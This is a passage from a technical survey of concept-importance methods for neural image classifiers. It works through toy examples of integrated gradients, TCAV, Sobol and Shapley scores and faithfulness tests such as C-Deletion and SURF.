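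The toy dictionary has the concept vectors fur = (2, 0, 1) and grass = (0, 1, 1), with coefficients u = (2, 1). Suppose a dog class has the weight vector w_c = (0.5, −1, 0.5) and the constant b_c = 0.2. Then fur · w_c = 1.5 and grass · w_c = −0.5, so fur scores 2 × 1.5 = 3 and grass scores 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The scores add up to 2.5, which is the difference between the logit of the reconstruction, 2.7, and the logit at the baseline, 0.2.

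The scores also depend on the dictionary. The alternative dictionary of fur and "fur on grass" rebuilds the same activation from one unit of each. With this dictionary, fur scores 1.5 and "fur on grass" scores 1.0. The total is still 2.5, but the importance of fur has halved and neither concept counts against the class. Exact integration therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity that comes from concept extraction.

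The closed form could save a lot of computing time. Kondapaneni and colleagues report that concept integrated gradients took 11.5 of the roughly 20 hours needed to compare a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using one graphics card. Both networks have a linear head at the penultimate layer, so if the output was the logit, a single matrix multiplication would have given the same scores.

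### Logits or probabilities

The integral matters again if the output is a probability. Suppose the toy model makes a yes-or-no decision and passes its logit through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The probability rises from σ(0.2) = 0.550 at the baseline to σ(2.7) = 0.937.

| Output and method | Fur | Grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, either method | 3.000 | −0.500 | 2.500 |
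| Probability, integrated gradients | 0.465 | −0.077 | 0.387 |
| Probability, gradient times input | 0.177 | −0.030 | 0.148 |

The actual change in probability is 0.387, which the integrated gradients match apart from rounding. Gradient times input accounts for less than half of it, because the sigmoid is already quite flat at a logit of 2.7. The trapezoidal rule is also beneficial here. With 30 steps it gives 0.465 for fur, whereas adding up the gradients at the end of each step, as in the original formula for pixels, gives 0.455.

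The sigmoid shrinks all the scores but keeps their ratio, since both concepts act through the same logit. A softmax over several classes has no such guarantee. Its gradient is

∂p_c/∂u_i = p_c(v_i · w_c − Σ_j p_j(v_i · w_j))

A concept raises the probability of class c only to the extent that it raises c's logit more than the average logit, with each class weighted by its current probability. For example, suppose a model has three classes, St Bernard, beagle and teapot, and no constant terms in its logits. In one image, fur adds 3 to the logits of both dogs, and a set of facial markings adds 1 to St Bernard alone. For the St Bernard logit, fur scores 3 and the markings score 1. For the St Bernard probability, which rises from 0.333 to 0.721, fur scores 0.154 and the markings score 0.234. Fur helps rule out the teapot early on the path, but it can't separate the two dogs, so it scores lower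 than the markings for the probability.

One argument for attributing probabilities is that adding the same amount to every logit changes the logit scores but not the prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan define their method for functions with outputs between 0 and 1, and a GitHub issue reposted as Lightrun's *Comment on IG tutorial on text* quotes them recommending the softmax output. However, a probability score depends on which other classes the model has, and it's harder to check because the linear formula no longer applies. Xplique's documentation recommends removing the softmax and working with logits. It also offers the compromise of explaining the difference between two logits. In the example, explaining the difference between the St Bernard and beagle logits gives fur a score of 0 and the markings a score of 1, and the formula remains linear.

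Xplique returns whatever the supplied model outputs for the chosen class, so a study that uses it could be explaining either logits or probabilities. Fel and colleagues state that they use the logit in their analysis of the penultimate layer. Kondapaneni and colleagues say the head produces logits when they explain their replacement test, but call its output "prediction probabilities" when they describe concept integrated gradients. Their ImageNet models come from the timm library, whose classifiers normally output logits, and their code follows Xplique, so logits seem more likely. If they did use probabilities, a concept shared by many similar classes would get a lower importance score than its effect on the logit suggests.

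### Two slips in the published formulas

Fel and colleagues give the closed form for a linear head as ½u_i(v_i · w_c), in the notation used here. The factor of ½ is a mistake. They differentiate G(αu) with respect to u, which introduces an extra α that integrates to ½ from 0 to 1. The definition uses the gradient of G at the point αu, which doesn't have the extra α. In the toy example, the printed formula would give 1.5 and −0.25, which add up to 1.25, half of the actual change in the logit. The mistake doesn't affect the ranking of the concepts or the optimality results that Fel and colleagues derive from that ranking.

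The other slip concerns the path, and it appears in both papers. The main text of *A Holistic Approach* and the appendix by Kondapaneni and colleagues use the point

αu' + (1 − α)(u − u')

At α = 1 the formula gives the baseline u', as it should for a path that runs from u to u'. At α = 0 it gives u − u' instead of u. Both groups use a baseline of zero, which makes these two equal, so the formula is correct in their case. Fel and colleagues also print the correct path in their appendix.

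Using the printed formula with a different baseline would give wrong scores for a nonlinear output. In the sigmoid example, if the baseline is one unit of fur and one of grass, only fur differs between the baseline and the image, and the probability rises by 0.169. Fur should therefore score 0.169, but the printed path would give it 0.231.

### What a baseline of zero means

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys no signal, such as a black image for object recognition. Setting all concept coefficients to zero is a natural counterpart, at least when the coefficients can't be negative, because zero is then the lowest possible value and means that the concept is absent.

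When every coefficient is zero, however, the rebuilt activation is the zero vector. In a ResNet, this would mean that no channel in the last layer responds anywhere in the image, which is unlikely for any photograph. The logit at the baseline is the constant b_c, which gives a probability of 0.55 in the toy example, so the scores explain only the rise from 0.55 to 0.94. With 1,000 classes and similar constants, the baseline probability would be about 0.001, much closer to the recommendation.

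A zero baseline also means that an absent concept always scores zero. Likewise, black areas of an image never receive any attribution when the baseline is black, as Seldon points out in the documentation for its explanation library. Yet the absence of a concept can be evidence. Suppose the alignment between stripes and the class "horse" is −2 and the average coefficient for stripes across many animal pictures is 0.5. For a picture without stripes, the zero baseline gives stripes a score of 0. If the baseline is the average coefficient, the score is (0 − 0.5) × (−2) = 1, because the picture has fewer stripes than usual and this favours "horse".

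A baseline of zero coefficients measures what the concepts contribute compared with having none of them, while a baseline of average coefficients measures what distinguishes this image from a typical one. If the sky concept has about the same coefficient in every blue jay photograph, it scores close to zero when the baseline is the average for that class, however well it aligns with the class weights.

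For vision transformers, the zero baseline can cause a numerical problem because the layer normalisation before the linear classifier divides the class token by its standard deviation. If the cut comes after the normalisation, the head is linear and the closed form holds. If the cut comes before, the normalisation is part of the head. Halving the activation also halves its standard deviation, so the normalised vector stays the same. The logit is therefore constant along almost the entire path and jumps to its baseline value in a tiny interval next to zero, where the small constant that prevents division by zero is no longer negligible. Thirty evenly spaced steps are too coarse to capture this jump, so the scores may not add up to anything near the change in output.

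In their layer-by-layer comparison, Kondapaneni and colleagues take ViT activations from the outputs of transformer blocks, before the final normalisation. They describe the head as the "final layer(s)", which could include or exclude this normalisation. If their importance scores start from the output of the last block, some of the difference they found between ResNets and ViTs could be an artefact of the scores. Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output for a few images would show whether this happened.

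### What the path leaves out

The path ends at the reconstruction uV rather than the actual activation a, so the scores add up to g(uV) − g(0), whereas the model's output is g(a). For a linear head, the missing part is the residual times the class weights, (a − uV) · w_c.

In the toy example, the residual was (0.2, 0.4, −0.4). With the dog class's weights, it contributes −0.5 to the logit, as much as grass does. The model's real logit is therefore 2.2, compared with 2.7 for the reconstruction. Checking that the scores add up would not reveal this gap, because that check compares their sum with the output for the reconstruction. Detecting the gap requires comparing g(uV) with g(a) separately.

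One could treat the residual as one more concept with a coefficient of 1. The path then ends at a, and all the scores add up to g(a) − g(0). With a linear head and the logit as output, the scores for fur and grass stay the same and the residual gets −0.5. With the sigmoid, the scores for fur and grass change. Fur's rises from 0.465 to 0.526 because the path now stops at a logit of 2.2, where the curve is steeper. An incomplete dictionary can therefore distort the scores of the concepts it does contain.

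### From single images to a class

The formula gives one score per concept for each image or crop, so it can be used to explain a misclassified image, for which the usual ranking of concepts in the class may be wrong. Schrouff and colleagues argue that using the same method for single predictions and for the whole class also lets one compare an example directly with the class average.

Averaging over images is the simplest way to get a class-level score. With a linear head and logits, the average is the mean coefficient times v_i · w_c. The coefficients are non-negative in both NMF and semi-NMF, so a concept's score has the same sign in every image and doesn't cancel in the average. With probabilities, the sign can vary between images because it depends on which classes are competing. A concept that strongly raises the class probability in some images and strongly lowers it in others could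 have an average score near zero.

An average also hides how importance is distributed across images. Suppose concept A scores 2 in every image, while B scores 3 in half of the images and C scores 3 in the other half, and both score 0 elsewhere. A has the highest average, at 2 compared with 1.5 for B and C, but in every image either B or C is more important than A.

Fel and colleagues therefore describe a class with two more numbers. A concept's prevalence is based on how many images have it as their highest-scoring concept, so A has a prevalence of zero in this example. A concept's reliability is the model's accuracy on the images where it is the highest-scoring concept.

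They applied this to a ResNet-50. For the class "espresso", the concepts included foam and bubbles, latte art, a transparent cup with black liquid, the cup's handle and the coffee in the cup. The coffee was the most prevalent. For "lemon", the texture of the peel ranked highest in 90% of the images. A pile of round yellow objects was much less reliable, with an accuracy of only 40% on the images where it ranked highest.

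They also drew a map of each class that places images close together when their concept scores are similar. Images that look quite different can therefore be neighbours if the same concepts drive the prediction. With a linear head, each score is the coefficient multiplied by a number that is fixed for the class, so the map shows the dictionary's coefficients, stretched along the concepts that matter for the class.

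The single-image scores helped explain some of the model's mistakes. The model classified an orange as a lemon, apparently because of the peel texture, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape. These explanations are plausible, but a concept's low reliability does not prove that it causes errors. Photographs of piles of fruit may be hard to classify for other reasons, such as small objects or several kinds of fruit in one picture, and the model might do no better on them if it ignored the pile.

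## Other measures of concept importance

Concept integrated gradients track how the class score builds up as all the concepts grow from zero to their actual strength. Other measures describe different properties of the head, such as how the score would change with slightly more fur, or how much of it would remain without any fur. The results can differ between measures even when the head is linear.

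The toy dog class from the previous section can serve as a shared test case. Its logit is G(u) = 1.5u_1 − 0.5u_2 + 0.2, where u_1 is the fur coefficient and u_2 the grass coefficient. The example image has u_1 = 2 and u_2 = 1, so fur contributes 3, grass contributes −0.5 and the logit is 2.7.

### Gradients and TCAV

The gradient ∂G/∂u_i measures how fast the logit changes with the amount of a concept. For the dog class, it is 1.5 for fur and −0.5 for grass. These slopes are the same for every image, so grass gets −0.5 even in a photograph without any grass.

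Kim and colleagues based TCAV on the same quantity. They scale the concept vector v to length one and compute the directional derivative S = v · ∇g(a), the rate at which the logit changes as the activation moves along v. They then reduce the results for a whole class to one number:

TCAV score = (number of images of the class with S > 0) / (number of images of the class)

For example, if moving towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for 90 out of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9. The score uses only the sign of each change, although Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the size.

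With a linear head, S is the same for every image, so the TCAV score of a logit can only be 1 or 0. Fur scores 1 and grass scores 0. A concept with a slope of 0.001 would also score 1, so at the penultimate layer TCAV can't rank the concepts that favour a class. It is more informative at earlier layers, where the sign of S can change from image to image.

Even a random set of example images produces a concept vector. To filter out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the vector many times, typically 500, and test whether the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. A concept with a tiny but consistent effect still passes this test.

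Gradient times input, u_i ∂G/∂u_i, takes into account how much of the concept the image contains. As the previous section showed, it gives the exact contributions, 3 and −0.5, when the head is linear, but it can be badly wrong when the head is curved.

Gradients can also change erratically between neighbouring points. In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues argue that the directional derivative gets noisier the further the chosen layer is from the output. SmoothGrad deals with this by adding random noise δ to the coefficients and averaging the gradient over many draws:

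φ_i = E[∂G(u + δ)/∂u_i]

Fel and colleagues use 30 draws with a standard deviation of 0.1 in *A Holistic Approach*. On the linear head, every draw has the same gradient, so SmoothGrad returns the slopes, 1.5 and −0.5.

VarGrad uses the same draws but takes the variance of the gradient instead of the mean. It measures how much a concept's effect varies near the image, so a concept can be decisive for the class and still score zero. On a linear head, every concept scores zero.

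### Removing concepts

Occlusion sets one coefficient to zero and measures how far the logit drops:

φ_i = G(u) − G(u with u_i = 0)

Occlusion scores a concept by how much the logit falls when the concept is removed. Removing fur lowers the logit from 2.7 to −0.3, so fur scores 3. Removing grass raises it to 3.2, so grass scores −0.5. Occlusion needs no gradients, so it works even when the head is not differentiable. It also handles a single saturated concept correctly, because it compares the output with and without the concept.

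The weakness of occlusion is that it removes only one concept at a time. RISE instead multiplies the coefficients by a mask m of random numbers between 0 and 1. The score of concept i is the average output over masks that leave this concept at full strength:

φ_i = E[G(u ⊙ m) | m_i = 1]

Here u ⊙ m multiplies each coefficient by its mask value. Fur scores 3 − 0.25 + 0.2 = 2.95 and grass scores 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2. Grass lowers the logit, but its score is positive because the score includes the constant and half of fur's contribution. Only the differences between RISE scores are meaningful. Subtracting the average output over all masks, 1.45, leaves 1.5 and −0.25, which are half of each concept's contribution.

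HSIC, short for Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly the output depends on whether a concept is switched on. It uses N random masks of zeros and ones:

φ_i = Tr(KHLH) / (N − 1)²

K contains the similarity between each pair of masks for concept i, L contains the similarity between the corresponding outputs, and H subtracts averages. If similarity is defined as a plain product and there are many masks, the score is the squared covariance between the mask and the logit, which is 0.563 for fur and 0.016 for grass. Other definitions of similarity can detect more complicated forms of dependence, but none of them shows whether a concept raises or lowers the logit.

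### Sobol indices

CRAFT takes its importance measure from sensitivity analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how uncertainty in a function's inputs affects its output. The question is how much of the variation in the output would remain if only one concept varied. With random masks between 0 and 1, the total Sobol index is

S_i = E[Var(G(u ⊙ m) | all mask values except m_i)] / Var(G(u ⊙ m))

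A random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so fur accounts for a variance of 3²/12 and grass for 0.5²/12. The indices are 9/9.25 = 0.973 for fur and 0.25/9.25 = 0.027 for grass.

Squaring loses the sign, so a user might conclude that grass is weak evidence for the dog when it is evidence against the dog. Squaring also exaggerates differences, so fur's contribution is six times as large as that of grass, but its index is 36 times as large. Because of the division by the total variance, an image with contributions of 0.3 and −0.05 would get the same two indices, so the indices don't measure how strongly the concepts affect the logit overall.

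The total index captures interactions between concepts. If the output were the product u_1u_2, with both concepts equally present, each would get an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. The indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues found that Sobol indices ranked concepts better than TCAV in deletion and insertion tests, which remove or add concepts in order of importance. *FACE* (2025), a later concept extraction method, uses Sobol indices for this reason. But TCAV may be easy to outperform near the output, where counting signs gives many concepts the same score.

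### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the members of a team. Applied to concepts, this is the Shapley–Shubik method from the previous section, with concepts as the features. If R(S) is the result with only the concepts in the set S, and there are k concepts in total, then

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [R(S with i added) − R(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. If the result is the dog logit, fur adds 3 whether or not grass is already there, and grass always adds −0.5. The Shapley values are therefore the contributions again.

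ConceptSHAP, introduced in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019), uses the same formula but takes the result R to be the completeness score described earlier. It therefore measures how much a concept helps to recover correct predictions across a dataset, while the other scores here concern the output for a class.

Yeh and colleagues use the exclusive-or function to argue that gradients can miss important concepts. For two concepts, the function outputs 1 if exactly one is present and 0 otherwise, and can be written as u_1 + u_2 − 2u_1u_2. Its slope for the first concept is +1 when the second is absent and −1 when it is present. If all combinations are equally common, the TCAV score is therefore 0.5, which indicates no effect in Kim and colleagues' test. HSIC scores can be just as misleading. When the image contains both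 concepts and the masks are on-off, the output is independent of either mask on its own, so both concepts score zero. The total Sobol index, by contrast, is 1 for each concept.

ConceptSHAP also assigns importance to both concepts here. Either concept alone predicts no better than guessing, so its completeness is 0, while the pair has a completeness of 1, so each concept gets a score of 0.5. By contrast, the Shapley values for the output on a single image with both concepts are zero, because the output is the same as it would be with neither.

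A concept can have a higher ConceptSHAP score than another but a smaller effect on the output. In one of Yeh and colleagues' experiments, on a film review classifier, adding phrases from a harshly negative concept to the reviews lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding phrases from a milder negative concept lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 compared with 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps the classifier recognise weakly negative reviews, which are harder to classify correctly.

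### Results and costs side by side

The table shows the scores for the dog class, together with the number of passes through the head for one image and ten concepts. For the gradient methods, a pass includes the backward computation.

| Measure | Fur | Grass | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| TCAV score | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −0.5 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.5 | −0.5 | 30 |
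| VarGrad | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Occlusion | 3 | −0.5 | 11 |
| RISE | 2.95 | 1.2 | One per mask |
| HSIC (plain products) | 0.563 | 0.016 | One per mask |
| Total Sobol index | 0.973 | 0.027 | At least 352 |
| Shapley value | 3 | −0.5 | 1,024 |

The Sobol figure is based on the settings in *A Holistic Approach* by Fel and colleagues, which are 32 base masks and the Jansen estimator. This estimator compares each base mask with copies that each differ in one concept, so it needs 32 × 11 outputs. Computing Shapley values requires the output for every subset of the concepts, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional concept.

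ConceptSHAP takes even more computation, because finding the completeness of a subset involves training a small network that maps the concept scores back to activations. On a dataset of animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues had 53 concepts, which form about nine quadrillion subsets, so the sum over subsets has to be approximated.

When the head is linear, the closed form gives the concept contributions directly, so these other measures add little. Their extra passes are useful when the head is nonlinear and concepts interact.

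### Redundancy in transformers

Occlusion can also underrate concepts that can substitute for each other. Suppose a class score is 4 if the image contains fur or whiskers, and 0 if it contains neither. In an image with both, removing either one leaves the score at 4, so occlusion gives both an importance of zero. Shapley values give each an importance of 2.

Transformers are especially prone to this. Each self-attention layer contains several attention heads, which process the vectors in parallel and can pick up similar information. (These are unrelated to the head g, the upper part of a network cut in two.) If one attention head loses a piece of information, another may still supply it. Masking a single concept therefore had little effect on the performance of the video transformers that Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) studied in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept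 Discovery*.

Their concepts are groups of similar regions in a video, found separately within each attention head. To remove a concept, they set the activations in its regions to zero. This removes everything the attention head represents there, whereas setting a concept coefficient to zero removes only one direction.

Their alternative, Concept Randomized Importance Sampling (CRIS), removes a large share of the concepts at once, across all layers and attention heads:

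1. Choose a random set of concepts and mask all of them.
2. Run the video through the network and record how much performance falls.
3. Repeat this 4,000 times, or 8,000 times for a model whose scores took longer to settle.
4. Score each concept by adding up the falls in performance from the runs in which it was masked, and dividing by the total number of runs.

Adding a third concept, grass, that has no effect on the fur-or-whiskers score shows why this helps. If each concept is masked half of the time, whiskers are also masked in half of the runs where fur is masked, so the average loss for fur is 2, and the same holds for whiskers. When grass is masked, fur and whiskers are both masked in only a quarter of the runs, so the average loss is 1. Fur and whiskers therefore rank above grass, whereas occlusion gives all three a score of zero. CRIS would halve these averages because it divides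 by all runs, but the order would stay the same. As with RISE, an irrelevant concept doesn't score zero, so only the ranking is informative.

The share of masked concepts has to be high because every copy of the information must disappear before performance falls. If five attention heads carry the same information, masking half of all concepts removes all five copies in about 3% of runs, and masking 80% does so in about 33%.

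Kowal and colleagues compared CRIS with occlusion on two models. TCOW follows an object through a video even when something hides it, and VideoMAE classifies actions such as "dropping something into something". They removed concepts in order of importance and summarised how performance changed. With both methods scoring concepts from the same random crops, the results were:

| Model and order of removal | Occlusion | CRIS |
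|---|---|---|
| TCOW, most important first (lower is better) | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| TCOW, least important first (higher is better) | 0.274 | 0.284 |
| VideoMAE, most important first (lower is better) | 0.240 | 0.157 |
| VideoMAE, least important first (higher is better) | 0.300 | 0.607 |

Kowal and colleagues report that, with concepts from their own extraction method, CRIS clearly beat occlusion on both transformers, VideoMAE and TCOW. Integrated gradients did almost as well as CRIS on TCOW but much worse on VideoMAE. They attribute CRIS's results to how it handles redundancy, but this doesn't explain why integrated gradients worked so well on TCOW.

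The test probably favours CRIS somewhat over occlusion, because it removes many concepts together, as CRIS does when it computes the scores. In a more practical test, Kowal and colleagues used CRIS to rank VideoMAE's attention heads by their importance for six kinds of spilling, then pruned the lowest-ranked third. Accuracy on new videos of these actions rose from 37.1% to 41.4%, and computation fell by a third.

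How much redundancy matters for image transformers depends on where the network is cut. Kowal and colleagues remove concepts inside single attention heads, so information can still flow around the removed concepts. If the network is cut at one layer and the layers after the cut receive only the reconstruction uV, no information can bypass the cut, but two concepts in the dictionary can still substitute for each other. At the penultimate layer, the logit is a sum of contributions, so one concept can't mask the effect of removing another in this way.

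### Sparse autoencoder features

Importance scores that take little compute are useful for sparse autoencoders, which can have thousands of concepts, usually called features. In the DINOv2 dictionary described earlier, about 200 concepts are active at a time, so occlusion would need about 200 passes for a single activation vector, while a gradient method scores them all in one pass.

Attribution patching, a common shortcut, estimates the effect of replacing a coefficient u_i with a baseline value u'_i as (u_i − u'_i) ∂G/∂u_i. With a baseline of zero, this is gradient times input and has the same weakness under saturation. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) cites recent work that combines attribution patching with integrated gradients to improve the estimate. The paper itself adapts LibraGrad, a gradient-based method for attributing predictions to inputs,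 to score sparse autoencoder features in vision transformers, and reports significantly more faithful explanations.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares four importance scores for features in language models. Two remove a feature, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average. The other two are gradient times activation and integrated gradients, both summed as absolute values, which loses the sign. All four measure the effect on the model's loss instead of a class logit.

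The paper uses each score to measure the overlap between lists of the 50 most important features. For a standard autoencoder on the model Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap varied with the score, from 39.5% with either kind of removal to 17% with gradient times activation and 11% with integrated gradients. For a variant that lets the main direction of variation bypass the autoencoder, the overlap was between 93% and 96.5% with all four scores.

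The paper also checks whether its integrated gradients use enough steps, rather than fixing the number in advance. It starts with 16 intervals and doubles them, up to 128, until the scores add up to within 1% of the actual change in the loss. At least 48 of the top 50 features must then stay the same when the number of intervals is doubled again. The same check would work for image classifiers, where Fel and colleagues and Kondapaneni and colleagues always use 30 steps.

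## Testing whether importance scores are faithful

An importance score is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Nobody knows the true importance of a concept in a real network, so researchers have to test scores indirectly. They either remove concepts and record how the output changes, or predict the output from the concepts and their scores and measure the error.

### Deletion, insertion and μFidelity

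*A Holistic Approach* adapted three tests from pixel attribution. They are easier to follow if the toy dog class has a third concept, snout. Its coefficient is 0.5 and its slope is 2, so it contributes 1 to the logit. Fur still contributes 3 and grass −0.5. With the constant of 0.2, the logit is 3.7.

C-Deletion removes concepts one at a time:

1. Compute the concept coefficients of an image and rank the concepts by importance.
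2. Set the coefficient of the top-ranked concept to zero, rebuild the activation, pass it through the head and record the output.
3. Do the same with the next concept, leaving the earlier ones at zero, until no concepts remain.
4. Plot the output against the share of concepts removed and compute the area under the curve.

A smaller area is better, because removing the most important concepts first should make the output fall early. If a score ranks the concepts as fur, snout, grass, removing them in that order takes the logit from 3.7 to 0.7, then −0.3, then 0.2, and the area is 0.78. If the score ranks snout above fur, the logit is still 2.7 after the first removal, and the area is 1.45.

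C-Insertion starts with all coefficients at zero and restores the concepts, so a large area is good. In the proofs in the paper's appendix, the highest-scoring concept is added first. The main text describes adding concepts in increasing order of importance, which must be a mistake. When fur is added first, the logit rises from 0.2 to 3.2 and then 4.2, before falling to 3.7, and the area is 3.12.

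C-μFidelity also takes the size of the scores into account. It uses random sets S, each containing the same number of concepts. For each set, one adds up the importance scores φ_i and measures how far the output falls when all the concepts in the set are removed together. The result is the Pearson correlation between the two:

μF = corr over S of [ Σ_{i in S} φ_i , G(u) − G(u with u_i = 0 for every i in S) ]

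The table shows how three scores from the previous section do on the toy image, with sets of two concepts for C-μFidelity.

| Score | Fur | Snout | Grass | C-Deletion (lower is better) | C-Insertion (higher is better) | C-μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.78 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| Gradient | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.45 | 2.45 | 0.70 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 3.12 | 0.93 |

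The gradient does worst because it ignores how much of each concept the image contains. Sobol indices rank the concepts correctly but exaggerate the differences between them, and only C-μFidelity detects the exaggeration. In each row, the deletion and insertion areas add up to 3.9, the full logit plus the constant. The areas always add up to the full logit plus the constant when the head is linear and the output is the logit, so C-Insertion then adds no information to C-Deletion.

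### Better results near the output

Fel and colleagues ran the three tests at four depths of a ResNet-50, with eight importance scores and ten ImageNet classes. Averaged over the eight scores, the results on all three tests were best at the end of the network.

Each layer has its own dictionary, so this comparison partly reflects the dictionaries. If an early layer's dictionary reconstructs the activations poorly, the model's output for the full reconstruction may be low. That would reduce the insertion area, making the importance scores look worse, but it would also reduce the deletion area, making them look better. C-Deletion also favoured the last block, so low outputs from poor early dictionaries can't explain the whole trend.

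Fel and colleagues proved that, at the penultimate layer, integrated gradients, gradient times input, occlusion and RISE are optimal on all three tests if the output is the logit.

The proof relies on the logit being a sum in which each concept contributes u_i(v_i · w_c). Removing several concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions, so for any number of concepts, the largest fall comes from removing those with the largest contributions. Ordering concepts from largest to smallest contribution is therefore the best choice at every step of C-Deletion, and the same argument works for C-Insertion. Fel and colleagues express this in terms of matroids, mathematical structures in which taking the best available item at each step leads to the best overall set.

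Integrated gradients, gradient times input and occlusion give scores equal to the contributions, and RISE gives half of each contribution plus a constant, so all four rank the concepts in this order. For C-μFidelity, the fall in the logit is exactly the sum of the contributions in the set, so the correlation is 1. The constant in RISE doesn't affect the correlation because all the sets are the same size. However, the result for RISE assumes an exact average over masks, and with a limited number of random masks, RISE could swap two concepts of similar importance.

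Other scores can also be optimal on C-Deletion and C-Insertion if they sort the concepts correctly. Sobol indices do so whenever no concept lowers the class logit. If grass contributed −2 instead of −0.5, its Sobol index would be higher than snout's. C-Deletion would then remove grass second, which would raise the logit.

### Perfect scores for incomplete explanations

Importance scores can pass these tests perfectly even if the concepts don't explain the output, because the tests compare the full reconstruction uV with partial reconstructions and never use the actual activation a. An earlier toy example had a logit of 3.2, of which fur contributed 0, grass 1.0 and the residual 2.2. Integrated gradients would pass all three tests perfectly there, although the two concepts account for less than a third of the logit. Integrated gradients would also pass with the alternative dictionary of fur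 and "fur on grass", which gives fur only half as much importance.

The theorems don't extend to earlier layers either. Fel and colleagues stress that the result is "only true for the concepts in the penultimate layer". Suppose the concepts come from an earlier layer, and an image scores 4 points if it contains fur, whiskers or both, plus 1 point if it contains a collar. In an image with all three, the best single concept to remove is the collar, which lowers the score from 5 to 4. The best pair to remove is fur and whiskers, which lowers it to 1. A ranking that starts with the collar can't have fur and whiskers as its first two concepts, so no importance score can be optimal at every step.

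Probabilities cause a similar problem even at the penultimate layer. In the earlier example with three classes, fur added 3 to the logits of both dogs and the facial markings added 1 to St Bernard alone. Removing fur lowers the St Bernard probability from 0.72 to 0.58, while removing the markings lowers it to 0.49. If we removed concepts in order of their contribution to the St Bernard logit, we would wrongly remove fur first.

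The tests also use a baseline of zero, so a score that uses the average coefficient as its baseline could do badly on C-Deletion even if it correctly identifies what distinguishes an image from a typical one.

### Objections to deletion

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether. They point out that nearly every extraction method came with its own test. ACE covers a concept's pixels with grey, MCD fills them in with plausible content, HU-MCD masks them, and CRAFT sets the concept's coefficient to zero. Nobody had compared these tests.

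One of their objections is that it's unclear how to delete a concept. A good baseline would remove the whole concept and leave the others unchanged, but research on pixel attribution has found that common baselines don't guarantee this. Averaging the output over plausible values of the missing feature is more accurate, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many dimensions.

They also object that deletion can produce activations unlike any that real images produce. A highly nonlinear model may behave unpredictably on such activations, so the change in output may have little to do with the removed concept. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack that exploited this problem for input features. Its designers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features of real inputs.

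The argument about unrealistic activations is weak for logits at the penultimate layer. A linear head computes w_c · a + b_c for every activation, realistic or not, so removing fur from the toy image lowers the logit by exactly 3. The argument is much stronger at earlier layers, where the remaining layers are nonlinear. It is also strong for tests that alter pixels, because the edited image passes through the whole network. Probabilities are an intermediate case because the softmax is a known function, but removing a concept changes the logits of all classes at once, possibly to a combination that no photograph would produce.

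How to delete a concept is still a problem even with a linear head. If the dictionary contains "fur on grass", removing that concept also removes some fur. The calculation is exact, but it may not answer what a person meant when they asked what the model would do without grass.

### SURF, a test based on prediction

Another way to test faithfulness is to predict the model's output from the explanation, without deleting anything. The rule that turns concepts into a prediction is called a surrogate. The explanation is faithful in this sense if the surrogate's predictions match the model's outputs.

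Kumar and Ahuja discuss two earlier tests of this kind. ICE rebuilds the activation from the concepts and feeds it to the head. ConceptSHAP's completeness score does the same, but uses a small trained network to rebuild the activation. Both tests measure the error only for the correct or predicted class, and neither uses the importance scores, so replacing all the scores with random numbers would not change the result.

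Their own test, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies each coefficient by its importance and adds up the products. In the notation used here, the predicted logit of class c is

ẑ_c = Σ_i α_{c,i} u_{c,i} + b_c

where u_{c,i} is the coefficient of concept i in the dictionary for class c, and α_{c,i} is the importance of that concept for the class. SURF then compares the predictions with the model's outputs in two ways. The logit error is the average absolute difference over all images and classes. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over images. It ranges from 0 to 1.

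To compare SURF with the earlier tests, Kumar and Ahuja used three artificial explanations of a ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a dataset with 101 object classes. The first explanation is perfect. It has one concept per class, with the direction of the classifier's weight vector for that class and an importance equal to the vector's length. The second has the same concepts but random importance scores, and the third has random concepts and random scores. A good test should give no error for the first explanation, a larger error for the second and the largest for the third. The table gives the probability errors, averaged over ten runs.

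| Test | Perfect | Random importance | Random concepts and importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Only SURF gives the expected order. Even with random importance scores, its surrogate has the same top class as the model for 97.5% of images, so a matching top class can be weak evidence that the rest of the output matches.

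The random explanation scores best on ConceptSHAP's test, but this may be because the test's small network was poorly trained. In principle, the network could reproduce the logits from the perfect explanation by multiplying the concept coefficient by a fixed vector q for which w_c · q equals the length of w_c for every class. Such a vector exists if the 101 weight vectors are linearly independent, which is likely in 2,048 dimensions.

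SURF's success is also partly guaranteed by the setup. Its surrogate has the same form as a linear classifier, so the perfect explanation, which consists of the classifier's own weights, must give zero error. The check shows that SURF reacts to wrong importance scores, but not that it can correctly rank the imperfect explanations that real methods produce.

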